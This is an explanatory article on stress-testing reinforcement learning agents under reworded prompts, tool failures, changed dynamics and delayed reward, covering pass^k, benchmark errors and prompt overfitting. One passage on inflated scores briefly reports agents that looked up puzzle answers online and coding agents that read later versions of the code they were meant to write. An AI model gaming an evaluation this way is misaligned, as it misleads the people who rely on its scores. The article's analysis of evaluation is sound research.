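# Stress-testing reinforcement learning agents with reworded prompts, failed tools, changed dynamics and delayed reward

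## Reinforcement learning agents and how they are usually tested

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by trial and error. The system acts, it receives a number called the reward that measures how good the result was, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. A system that chooses actions step by step to complete a task is called an agent. Researchers first used these methods to train agents for games and robots, and now apply them to language models that call software tools such as search engines, databases and booking systems.

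Developers usually score a reinforcement learning agent on tasks like the ones it trained on, with every tool working. A stress suite repeats the tasks under worse conditions. The user words the request differently, a tool times out, a booking system follows new rules, or the reward for a good action comes many steps late. Each change is called a stressor, and the suite measures how far the success rate falls.

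### One flight, three tools

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight from Boston to Denver on Friday for Ana Ruiz. The agent has three tools. Search returns a list of flights with their fares, hold reserves a seat for a short time, and confirm turns the hold into a booking. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) includes a travel test with nearly the same tools, and finding the cheapest flight is one of its harder tasks.

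A run, which many papers call an episode, is one attempt at the task, from the request to the end. The *state* is everything true of the situation at a given moment, including the fares, the seats left, the reservations in the airline's database and whether the hold service is up. The agent sees only part of the state, called the *observation*, which consists of the user's message, the tool descriptions and whatever the tools have returned so far. An *action* is a tool call with its details filled in, or a message to the user. The *transition* is how the action changes the state. For instance, after a successful hold, the flight has one fewer seat left and a countdown starts.

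The *reward* here is 1 if the run ends with a confirmed reservation on the cheapest flight in Ana Ruiz's name, and 0 otherwise. Gupta's travel test works similarly, using a short program that looks up the reservation and checks its status and the passenger's name, regardless of what the agent wrote to the user. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action from what it has seen. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model's neural network.

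A perfect run takes three tool calls, but one of Gupta's agents averaged 5.4 per travel task even when no tool failed.

### The same example in symbols

Theorists write this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the agent does not see the state itself. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, set out the version for tool use as a list of six items, ⟨S, A, P, R, Ω, O⟩. S, A and Ω are the sets of possible states, actions and observations. The other three are rules:

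- O(o | s) is the probability that the agent reads observation o when the state is s.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.

At step t the agent has a history hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), and its policy π assigns a probability π(aₜ | hₜ) to each possible next action. The agent needs the history because a single observation rarely contains enough information. If the hold tool returns only a reference number, the agent has to look back at the search results to know which fare the number belongs to. The agent cannot recover some facts even from the full history. For example, when a hold call times out, the agent gets the same message whether or not the seat is on hold.

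Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in a run, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17.

Each of the four stressors changes one part of this machinery.

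| Stressor | Part that changes | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | O, what the agent reads | The user asks for "the lowest fare" where the original request had "the cheapest flight" |
| Tool outage | P, for some calls | The first hold call times out |
| Changed dynamics | P, throughout the run | Holds expire after two minutes, where they used to last twenty |
| Delayed reward | The timing of R | Credit for choosing the right flight comes only after the airline issues the ticket |

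The first row depends on Zhou and colleagues' choice to count the user's intent as part of the hidden state. Two wordings of the same request are then two observations of a single state, so rewording the request does not change the task.

The sorting is a little artificial all the same. A timeout also reaches the agent as text, and a new name for one of a tool's parameters alters both the description that the agent reads and the calls that succeed. The sensible convention is to file a stressor under the part where the change begins. (Zhou and colleagues also have a group of "reward" changes, but these are misleading labels on tools, about their cost or speed for example, and have nothing to do with delay.)

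Unlike the other changes, delay alters only the timing of the reward. A trained policy chooses actions based on observations and past actions, which normally don't include the reward. Delay therefore does most of its harm during training, when the learning method has to work out which of many earlier actions earned the reward.

### How language models learn to use tools

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then score the responses it generates and adjust the network to make high-scoring responses more likely. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the early form of this training as a single-step decision process, with one prompt, one response and one score. Training an agent involves many steps. The model can write text or call a tool, and the call may fetch information or change something in the environment.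 The reward may come for finishing the task, for partial progress, or for both. ToolRL, a public training recipe that Zhou and colleagues take as their starting point, uses 4,000 examples and rewards the model for naming the right tool and filling in the right parameters.

Two algorithms recur in this literature. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for mathematics questions. GRPO compares several runs of the same task and favours those that scored above the group's average. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which adds credit for single steps by comparing different actions that the agent took from the same state. *State2State* (2026), for example, uses GiGPO as the optimizer to test its own training method. This matters for stress testing because both algorithms learn from differences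 between runs, so no run can earn credit for a sensible retry if no tool ever fails in the group.

The harness is the software that shows the model its tools, passes on its calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together. A harness that silently retries every failed call, for example, would make a brittle model look robust. The harness is also the natural place to inject a fault, since every call passes through it. In Zhou and colleagues' outage tests, the harness intercepts the model's first tool call and returns an error message instead of the real result.

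### The ordinary test

Developers usually test an agent on tasks that it has not trained on but that come from the same range as its training tasks (in-distribution tasks). They supply tools that always work, let the agent try each task once, and report the share of tasks it completes. Feng and colleagues, for instance, trained agents in ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, and in WebShop, a simulated online store, and scored them in the same two environments. This is a good way to find out whether one training method beats another, which is what they wanted to know.

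Benchmarks for finished models follow much the same pattern. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer service benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated user and works on a database that it can reach only through tools. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. At the end of a run, a program compares the database with the one correct result and checks that the agent gave the user any figures they needed. The tools are deterministic, so the same call on the same database always gives the same answer. They return an error only when the agent makes a bad call, such as one that names a payment method that does not exist.

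τ-bench is less sterile than this may sound. A language model plays the user and phrases the request a little differently each time, so some variation in wording gets in. Yao and colleagues also proposed pass^k, the chance that all of k runs of the same task succeed. But the main number they report is still the average over tasks, and others who took up the benchmark often kept only that. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 language models on the 50 airline tasks and listed one accuracy figure for each, with Claude Opus 4.1 at 54% and DeepSeek R1 at 10%. Newer models have replaced these, but the format has lasted. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe average task success as the dominant way to evaluate agents, and Zhou and colleagues find that the common tool-use benchmarks assume well-formed requests, stable tool descriptions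 and tools that do not fail. A user meets other conditions, and the average carries no information about them.

### Stress suites, attacks and harder benchmarks

A stress suite is a set of tasks that the tester runs both clean (with no stressor) and under several stressors, to compare the scores. Say an agent books the right flight in 80% of clean runs and in 60% of runs with outages. Its clean score is 80%, its drop is 20 percentage points, and its retention is 60/80, or 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues calculate retention separately for tool faults, changes to the environment and paraphrased requests, dividing the accuracy under each by the clean accuracy. They cap each result at 1 so that a chance gain under stress doesn't raise it further.

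There is fair agreement on what belongs in such a suite. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists paraphrases, formatting changes, tool failures, changes of schema (the format in which a tool takes its inputs and returns its results) and mild shifts in conditions. Delayed reward is missing from that list and from the measures of Rabanser and colleagues. It comes from research on training, where it is a major concern for researchers such as Feng and colleagues, and a suite that includes it has to cover how the agent learned as well as how it performs.

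A stressor must leave the goal the same and still within reach. A hold service that fails once and then recovers qualifies. An airline that suspends the agent's account does not, unless the agent has another way to book, because a run that nobody could have completed reveals nothing about robustness. (It may reveal whether the agent admits defeat, which is worth knowing, but that calls for a different score.)

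This sets a stress test apart from an adversarial attack. An attacker searches for the input that does the most damage. Gupta points to programs that swap words in a sentence, keeping the meaning roughly intact, until a text classifier gets it wrong. If δ stands for one variation of the test conditions, a stress test estimates the average success rate over variations that turn up in ordinary use, while an attack looks for the minimum over everything the attacker is able to do:

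stress score = average of success(δ), with δ drawn from ordinary use

attack score = minimum of success(δ), over all δ open to the attacker

An agent can do well on average under natural variation and still fail badly under attack. If one paraphrase in ten thousand always makes the agent book the wrong city, the average barely changes, but an attacker needs only that paraphrase. Rabanser and colleagues therefore consider only natural variation and incidental faults, not attacks. In practice, the two kinds of testing can overlap. A tester who writes fifty paraphrases and keeps the five that lower performance most has begun to attack the agent, and should not report the result as what users will experience.

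A harder benchmark differs from a stress test because it changes the task itself. Gupta's travel tasks, for example, have two levels, booking a direct flight and finding the cheapest one. An agent that passes the first and fails the second may simply be bad at comparing fares. A stress test keeps the task the same, so a drop in the score that is larger than the noise between runs must come from the changed condition. Testers can tell a stressor from a new task by checking whether the same final reservation would still count as correct. If the user adds a remark about the weather in Denver, the same reservation is still correct, so the remark is a stressor. If the user adds that the flight must leave before noon, a different reservation may now be correct, so the tester has written a new task.

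### Where the idea comes from

Testing a system by varying its input and testing it by breaking its parts are both older than language-model agents. The first goes back to metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed in *Metamorphic Testing* for programs whose answers are hard to check. Their clearest example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. The answer is hard to check on a large network, but if every link runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. A tester can therefore swap the two points, run the program again and compare the two distances without knowing the true one. If they differ, the program has a bug.

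Gupta carries this over to agents by comparing final states instead of outputs. A request for "the cheapest flight" and a request for "the lowest fare" should leave the same reservation in the database, whatever steps the agent took. This mostly saves labour, because one answer key now works for any number of wordings. But a single mismatch doesn't prove a fault in an agent, as it does in the programs that Chen and colleagues had in mind, which return the same output every time. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so it may pass on one wording and fail on the next by luck. A tester therefore has to compare success rates over many runs.

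The second half comes from chaos engineering, which Basiri, Behnam and colleagues describe in *Chaos Engineering* (2017), based on their work at Netflix. The company ran a program called Chaos Monkey that shut down random machines in the live service during working hours, when engineers could respond. It did this because programmers tend to test the "happy path", on which nothing goes wrong, while real systems encounter crashes, delays and malformed data. Later experiments had a proper control group. To test whether viewers could do without the service that remembers where they stopped watching, the engineers would make it fail for a small group of users, leave it working for another, and compare how many videos each group started per second. A stress suite has the same design, with the clean runs as the control group.

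Netflix experimented on its live service because, in the view of Basiri and colleagues, no test environment fully reproduces the real one. The agent suites described here break simulated tools instead. This avoids affecting real passengers, but the same objection applies, because a suite contains only the faults its designer thought to include. Zhou and colleagues partly address this by tying each of their 22 kinds of disturbance to a documented case, either a bug report from a widely used agent framework or a peer-reviewed study.

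## Why a score under familiar conditions overstates reliability

An agent that books the right flight in 95% of clean runs will probably do worse for its users. The argument has three premises:

1. A success rate estimates the chance of success only under the conditions of the test.
2. Use brings other conditions often enough to matter.
3. The agent succeeds less often under those conditions.

If all three hold, the clean score is too high as an estimate of success in use.

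A thousand bookings made with every tool working don't show how an agent handles timeouts. Averaging returns across several conditions doesn't help much either, because the average can hide a decline. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein et al., 2024) describes three hypothetical agents that all average a return of 10 while conditions slowly worsen. One agent's returns never decline. Another starts with the highest returns and ends with the lowest because it has overfitted to its training environment, meaning it learned the environment's peculiarities along with the task.

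The other two premises are empirical, and they combine in a weighted average. Let w be the share of runs that take place under each condition, and p the success rate there:

success in use = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Condition | Share of use | Success rate | Share × rate | Failures per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | 0.95 | 0.570 | 30 |
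| Reworded request | 25% | 0.88 | 0.220 | 30 |
| Tool outage | 10% | 0.60 | 0.060 | 40 |
| Changed interface | 5% | 0.30 | 0.015 | 35 |
| All use | 100% | | 0.865 | 135 |

The agent succeeds in 86.5% of runs, 8.5 points below its clean score. Someone who trusted the clean score would expect 50 failures in a thousand runs, but the agent fails 135 times. More than half of those 135 failures come from outages and interface changes, which together make up only 15% of use.

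The overstatement is the sum of each condition's share of runs times the drop in success it causes, so a rare condition matters only if its drop is large. An interface change that lowers the success rate by 65 points has to occur in one run in 65 to lower overall success by one point. The second premise is the hardest to check because the shares have to come from records of real use. The bug reports that Zhou and colleagues collected show that such faults occur, but bug reports don't record how many runs went fine. The example also simplifies by letting only one thing go wrong per run, whereas suites such as ReliabilityBench combine stressors.

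### Shortcuts that training leaves alone

There is a reason specific to reinforcement learning to expect the third premise to hold. Training raises the expected return, which is itself a weighted average, with the weights q taken from training:

expected return = q₁G₁ + q₂G₂ + q₃G₃ + …

G is the policy's average return under each condition. If a condition never occurs in training, its weight is zero, so the policy's behaviour there does not affect the total.

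Suppose an agent is trained to book the cheapest flight, using a search tool that always lists that flight first. A policy that books the first flight earns the same reward as one that compares fares, so training doesn't favour comparing fares. An ordinary test uses the same search tool, so both policies get the same score. If the airline later changes the tool to sort flights by departure time, the first policy will book the wrong flight whenever the earliest isn't the cheapest.

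Developers add to the problem when they choose which version of the agent to keep. They save the network at intervals during training, score each saved version on validation tasks, and keep the best. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) points out that unstable training requires more frequent saving and testing to catch the best version. If twenty versions all have a true success rate of 80%, and the developer tests each on its own 100 tasks, the best one will score about 87% by chance. Testing the chosen version on fresh tasks corrects that error. But the choice also favours whichever version best suits the validation conditions, and fresh tasks from the same range don't reveal this.

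Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how little fresh tasks can reveal. They used GRPO to train two small language models on question-answering benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. They trained one copy on the official training questions and another, which they call the oracle, on the test questions themselves. Then they scored both on the test questions and calculated the *Oracle Performance Gap*:

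gap = (oracle's accuracy − ordinary model's accuracy) / oracle's accuracy

Training on the test questions barely raised scores here. The larger model scored 74.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, with or without that training. On HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 75.2% after ordinary training and 75.6% after training on the test questions. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, the gap never rose above about 1%. When the larger model learned by imitating worked solutions to the MATH problems instead, the gap was 35%.

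Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that unseen questions no longer test generalization. But the models may have learned a real skill that can be picked up equally well from either set of questions. If so, they needed few questions to learn it, since a tenth of the MATH training set already brought the larger model to 73.6%. A tiny gap means that the test questions resemble the training questions, but it doesn't show how the model would do on questions unlike them.

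Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 problems with similar meanings, then tested them on five sets of 80 problems at increasing distance from the training set. On the nearest set, the larger model gained 7.25 points over its untrained version. The gain shrank at every step and became a loss of 2.5 points on the farthest set. The smaller model went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. The losses amount to two or three problems out of 80, so they are weak evidence that training hurt performance on the farthest set. The steady decline in both models is better evidence, and it means that a test on nearby problems would have exaggerated the benefit of training.

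Their most dramatic result is less relevant here. They rewrote problems to include false rules, such as speed being time divided by distance, and the larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on the ordinary problems to 41.2% on the rewritten ones. It often ignored the new rule and applied the familiar one. But a new rule changes the correct answer, so the rewritten problems are new tasks rather than stressed versions of the old ones. None of the models called tools, and the comparison covers only trained models, so the habit may predate reinforcement learning.

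### When unfamiliar conditions are easier

The third premise is false for some conditions. In a study of simple grid games, noise sometimes helped the agents. A web service is also easier to run when its traffic is steady, even if the agent running it has never seen steady traffic.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, provide an example of the second kind. Their agents control how many copies of a web service run at once, and can add or remove up to two every 15 simulated seconds. An agent's reward is reduced for each running copy and for each violation, meaning a step on which the service responds too slowly or returns too many errors. The researchers trained six reinforcement learning algorithms on a single workload, with traffic that wandered at random, and tested them without retraining on that workload and five others. They repeated everything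 with five random seeds. They compared the agents with a simple rule that adds or removes copies to hold processor use near 70%.

The table gives the average number of violations in 240 steps for the rule and for two of the algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC).

| Workload | Rule | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering (the training workload) | 10.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 |
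| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regular cycle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady rise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random bursts | 30.0 | 13.7 | 8.1 |
| One sudden surge | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.9 |

Whether a score on the training workload overstates reliability depends on the agent and on the traffic that users bring. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, PPO did better on three of the five unfamiliar workloads than on the one it trained on, and it averaged 6.6 violations across all five, about half its training figure. SAC's average rose from 1.9 violations in training to 5.4 on the unfamiliar workloads. These counts don't support the paper's general conclusion that benchmarks limited to the training distribution "systematically overestimate deployed performance".

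The study also found that rankings change with the workload. The largest change was the rule's fall of four places, from first on constant traffic to last of the five workable systems on bursts. The researchers left two other algorithms out of the ranking because they failed so badly. A comparison on constant traffic would have shown no difference in violations between the rule and PPO, but on bursts PPO had 54% fewer, at 24% higher cost. Among the learned agents, the order at the top hardly changed. SAC had the lowest average, alone or tied, on every workload. The researchers rank it fourth on steadily rising traffic, but its average there rounds to zero, the same as PPO's.

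Even if success does fall under stress, a clean score might still identify the agents that will hold up best. Zinebi (2026), in *ARCUS-H*, tested this on 51 policies from eight algorithms and 12 simulated environments, including robots and Atari games. Eight stress schedules added noise to the sensors, disrupted the motors or corrupted the reward, and a composite score measured how stable each policy's behaviour remained. Over 979,200 runs, the correlation between clean reward and stability was 0.24. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that one quantity explains in the other, so clean reward explained 5.7% of the variance in stability. (A heading in Zinebi's summary of the results has 3.7%, which doesn't match the correlation given beneath it.)

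Policies with high rewards were slightly more stable on the whole, but the correlation is too weak to be of much use in choosing between them. Under sensor noise, for instance, SAC policies collapsed 92.5% of the time, meaning that their stability fell below a threshold based on each policy's own behaviour before the stress began. Policies trained with TD3, a related algorithm, collapsed 61.0% of the time with the same environments and training budget.

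The 5.7% is easy to over-interpret because stability here is different from success. The composite score includes how consistent and how random the policy's actions are, so a policy that sensibly changes its behaviour when a motor weakens may lose points. One stressor flips the sign of the reward, and Zinebi agreed with a critic that this changes only the logged reward, not what a trained policy does. The first version of *ARCUS-H*, which covered nine environments, took its headline correlation of 0.14 from that stressor.

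### Succeeding every time

So far, reliability has meant the average success rate, but many users need more than that. A travel office that gives the agent ten bookings wants all ten to be right. If each booking has a 0.95 chance of being right and the results are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

The measure pass^k, from τ-bench, applies the same idea to k runs of a single task, and a benchmark's pass^k is the average over its tasks. If task i succeeds with probability pᵢ and there are N tasks, then

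pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Nᵏ) / N

An agent's pass^k is calculated for each task and then averaged. Raising the average success rate to the power k gives too low a figure when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 0.90, and 0.90⁵ is 0.59, but its true pass^5 is the average of 1⁵ and 0.8⁵, which is 0.66. The gap can be much larger when k is large. If an agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth, its pass^k is 0.90 for every k, while 0.90 raised to the power k approaches zero as k grows.

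For ten different bookings drawn at random from the same mix, though, raising the success rate to the tenth power does give the chance that all ten succeed, because each booking is a new draw. Using the 0.865 from the earlier example lowers that chance from 0.60 to 0.23. This assumes that conditions change independently from one booking to the next. If a single condition lasted through all ten, the chance would be about 0.43, because most failures would then be concentrated in the batches run under difficult conditions.

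A tester has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. With c successes in n runs of a task, the standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Five successes in six runs give a pass^4 of C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 0.33. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 0.48, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

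*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applied this estimate to 18 recent models. The benchmark has 544 short questions in 136 families of four. Each family contains an original question and three close variants that change, for example, the names or the layout. A family qualified only if at least three of four people solved the original. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required four correct runs on each of the four questions in a family, sixteen in all, the average for those five models fell to 86%.

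Most of that fall comes from the variants and very little from repetition. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on one try and 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times. If its failures were independent, the second score would have been 91.5%, so nearly all of them must be on a few questions that it gets wrong every time. When it had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, it scored 92.4%. Failures on different variants of a question were close to independent. For the top 12 models, the score across all sixteen runs was only 2 to 8 points above what full independence would predict. A tester with a fixed budget of runs will therefore learn more from new variants than from repeating one wording, at least with models this consistent. Repetition is still informative for a weaker model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which fell from 68.7% on one try to 52.6% on four repeats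 of the same question.

None of this supports the third premise. The variants were about as hard as the originals, and Kelly and colleagues note that a wide gap is to be expected when a single failure in sixteen counts against the whole family. The 97% average is correct, and it misleads only a reader who takes it to mean that the model can be trusted with every version of an easy question. The 86% is not a forecast for ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. The questions involve no tools, and misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers.

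### Scores that are too low

A faulty benchmark can understate how well an agent performs even under the benchmark's own conditions. An audit found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous requests, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the records of individual runs and found that the benchmark had understated leading agents' pass^5 by nearly 50% because of errors and ambiguities in the airline tasks.

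*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A user asked the agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two flights remained, at $402 and $306. The agent made the right changes to the database and reported $708. The grader marked the answer wrong because the answer key had $1,628, which included the flights the user wanted to cancel.

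Agents can pass some flawed tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 of the 50 airline tasks (54%) on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, so it must have passed at least one that contains an error. Ambiguous tasks lower pass^k more than the average success rate. If an agent guesses the intended meaning half the time, the task contributes 0.5 to the average success rate but only 0.03 to pass^5.

Benchmark faults can also inflate scores. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that found the answers to security puzzles on blogs, and coding agents that read a later version of the code they were supposed to write. A clean score may therefore be wrong about clean conditions even without a stressor, and the errors can cancel. The earlier agent had a true clean rate of 0.95 and a rate of 0.865 in use. If one task in ten has an impossible answer key, its benchmark score will be 0.855, which is close to its rate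 in use but too low for the clean conditions the benchmark is meant to measure.

Impossible tasks also distort some of the numbers in a stress suite. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 0.95 under clean conditions and 0.60 under outages, a drop of 35 points. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, the measured rates will be 0.76 and 0.48, a drop of only 28 points. Retention, the outage rate divided by the clean rate, is 0.63 either way because the impossible tasks reduce both rates by the same factor.

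## Rewording the task

A paraphrase stressor replaces the user's request with a new wording for which the same end states count as success. Let c stand for the circumstances of the run, such as the date, the user's account and the contents of the database, and let Succ(w, c) be the set of end states that satisfy request w. Then w′ is a paraphrase of w if

Succ(w′, c) = Succ(w, c)

Whether two wordings make the same request depends on the circumstances, not on how similar they sound. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" are the same request if the user pays the company for only one service, but not if the user has both a phone plan and a video subscription with it. A tester therefore can't approve a pair of wordings once and reuse it for every account.

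Changing "the cheapest flight" to "a cheap flight" changes which answers are correct. If the fares are $180, $195 and $400, only the $180 flight is the cheapest, but the $195 flight is also cheap. If the tester makes this change and keeps the old answer key, an agent that sensibly books the $195 flight will fail. If the tester instead changes "a cheap flight" to "the cheapest flight" and keeps the old key, an agent that ignores the word "cheapest" and books the $195 flight will pass.

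A date given as "tomorrow" is harder to classify. On a Thursday, "tomorrow" and "Friday" refer to the same flight, but an agent that doesn't know today's date can't tell which day the user means. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) require that the best possible policy earn as much reward under the new wording as under the old. "Tomorrow" meets this condition only if the harness shows the agent the date (and, near midnight, the user's time zone). If the tester reuses the same prompt on Saturday, "tomorrow" will mean Sunday, but the answer key will still list the Friday flight.

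Several other changes to the text resemble paraphrase but test something else. A typo doesn't change the intended request, unless it falls on a name or number that the agent can't recover. An irrelevant remark tests whether the agent can ignore it. Leaving out the travel date makes the request underspecified, so the agent should usually ask for the date, and the old answer key no longer applies. Rewording a tool's description changes the developer's text, not the user's. Zhou and colleagues test typos, reworded requests, reworded tool descriptions and reworded parameter descriptions separately, and no model lost more than five points on average across the four. Renaming a tool changes the interface, because calls to the old name stop working.

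### Making and checking the new wordings

Testers usually have a language model reword the prompts, check that the meaning is unchanged, and run the agent on both versions. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B reword 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of single tool calls, without changing any value that the tool needs. One of the two researchers read 50 of the results and found no change of meaning. This check rules out widespread changes in meaning but could miss a small number. If ten of the 200 requests had changed meaning, a random sample of 50 would miss all ten about 5% of the time, and those ten could lower a score by five points.

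Checking every task is slower. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robot benchmark that changes wording along with much else, reviewed all 1,648 altered tasks in six rounds, with more than 82 hours of video, and corrected or removed the faulty ones.

When Zhou and colleagues used language models to write prompt variations, stronger models tended to correct typos silently or refuse to add them, so the researchers used the older GPT-4o mini to add typos.

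Equivalence is most doubtful in the most demanding paraphrases. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*, wrote 4,092 new instructions for a simulated robot arm, of 43 types. For "Turn on the stove", one type gives "The stove is still off" and another "Is the stove heating up?" People do make requests this way, but a robot that answered "no" to the question would not clearly be wrong. Kim and colleagues measure the difficulty of a paraphrase by its distance from the original:

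distance = 1 − (½ × keyword similarity + ½ × similarity of sentence structure)

They then give more credit for success on wordings further from the original. This is useful for comparing policies, but it treats distance only as a measure of difficulty, and a sentence can also be far from the original because its meaning has changed.

### When the scorer causes the drop

Rewording a request can change what a correct tool call looks like, which is why a paraphrase test should score the end state and not the text of the call. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor compared the text of each call with a list of accepted answers and did not run it. On the reworded requests, accuracy fell by 13% to 19% for five open-weight models and by 8% to 17% for four closed ones. These percentages are relative to the original scores. In percentage points, the drops range from 7 to 17.5. (The accuracies listed for Claude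 3.5 Haiku are identical to GPT-4o mini's and don't match the percentage printed beside them, so that row probably contains a copying error.)

Most of these failures may be due to the scoring rather than the agents. One request asked about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the scorer accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL". The reworded request used "Miami,FL", so the models sensibly entered "Miami, FL", which the scorer marked wrong. Mismatched parameter values like this made up 70% to 90% of the errors, and the researchers blame the scoring for most of the failures.

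Llama 3.1 70B failed 7 of the 200 original requests and 35 of the reworded ones. If 70% to 90% of those 35 failures were mismatched values, about 4 to 10 other failures remain, close to the original 7. The true drop could therefore be near zero, but the study doesn't separate harmless mismatches from wrong values.

"Miami, FL" is an error only if the weather service requires "Miami, Florida". In that case, the new wording did cause the agent to fail. Otherwise, the user gets the forecast. A tester can check this by running the call, so the 13–19% figure is better evidence about text matching than about agents.

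The study's second test is smaller and sounder. The researchers kept the original wording but added about three related tools to each task, and accuracy fell by 1% to 8%. Many of these errors were real mistakes. For example, one agent was asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League and fetched the whole league table instead of using the tool that looks up a single team.

### Agents tied to one prompt format

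Reinforcement learning can make an agent depend on its prompt's format. The harness normally presents every situation in one template, with the goal in one place and the possible actions in another. If every training run uses that template, relying on the layout is another shortcut that training doesn't penalize. Changing the template counts as a paraphrase by the definition above, although the developer usually makes this change, for instance when updating the harness.

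Aissi and colleagues call the result prompt overfitting: a policy trained on one format earns significantly less on another that carries the same information. They trained language models with PPO in two text environments. In BabyAI-Text the agent moves around a grid with six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". In TWC-Medium it tidies a room, putting two or three objects where they belong. The researchers wrote four formats:

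- P0 lists the possible actions, the goal, the observation and the inventory on separate lines.
- P1 gives the same items in a different order.
- P2 encloses each item in tags, as in an XML file.
- P3 runs everything together as ordinary prose.

After training on prompt P0 alone, the success rate fell by about 30% on P3 in TWC-Medium and by about 30% on P2 in BabyAI-Text. Larger models had the same problem. Llama 7B succeeded in 90% of TWC runs with P0, but in 72%, 75% and 79% with the other three prompts. The agents could only choose from a list of valid actions, so garbled output did not cause these failures. In one run with P2, an agent switched back and forth between two actions four times before continuing with the task.

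The next table gives average success over all four formats for two sizes of Flan-T5, a language model. The last column shows the results with the researchers' remedy.

| Environment and model size | Before training | Trained on P0 | Trained on all four | P0 plus remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWC-Medium, 78 million parameters | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| TWC-Medium, 780 million | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
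| BabyAI-Text, 78 million | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| BabyAI-Text, 780 million | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Training on P0 raised the average in every row. The agents still overfit, because their gain on P0 carried over only partly to other formats.

To find the cause, Aissi and colleagues compared the network's internal representations, the lists of numbers it turns prompts into. In the smallest model, two different situations in the same format had a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical direction. The same situation in two formats had a similarity of only 0.38. Both figures were almost the same before training, so reinforcement learning didn't create this grouping by format. The network learned to act well in the region that P0 prompts occupy, and much less of what it learned carried over to other regions.

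The remedy adds a term to the training loss:

max(0, d(same situation, two formats) − d(two situations, same format) + 1)

Here d is the squared distance between two representations. The term is zero only when the distance between the two versions of one situation is smaller than the distance between two different situations by at least 1. The agent still earns reward only with P0, but the network has to represent all four formats alike. The fairest test uses a fifth format that no model saw in training. On that format, the remedy reached success rates of 0.92, 0.86 and 0.76 in three models, compared with 0.77, 0.80 and 0.66 for ordinary training on all four formats.

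These models are tiny by current standards, and the most similar recent papers don't study agents. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images. Before reinforcement learning, a Qwen2.5 model did about equally well when the prompt template changed. GRPO training with a single template produced a gap of 2.9 points, and training with several templates reduced it to 1.1. In *PromptRL* (2026), paraphrasing the prompts lowered the score of an image generator trained with reinforcement learning from 0.92 to 0.81, while a pretrained generator's score stayed about the same. Because both papers also tested a model without this training, they are fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning can cause the problem, though the size of the effect varies a great deal.

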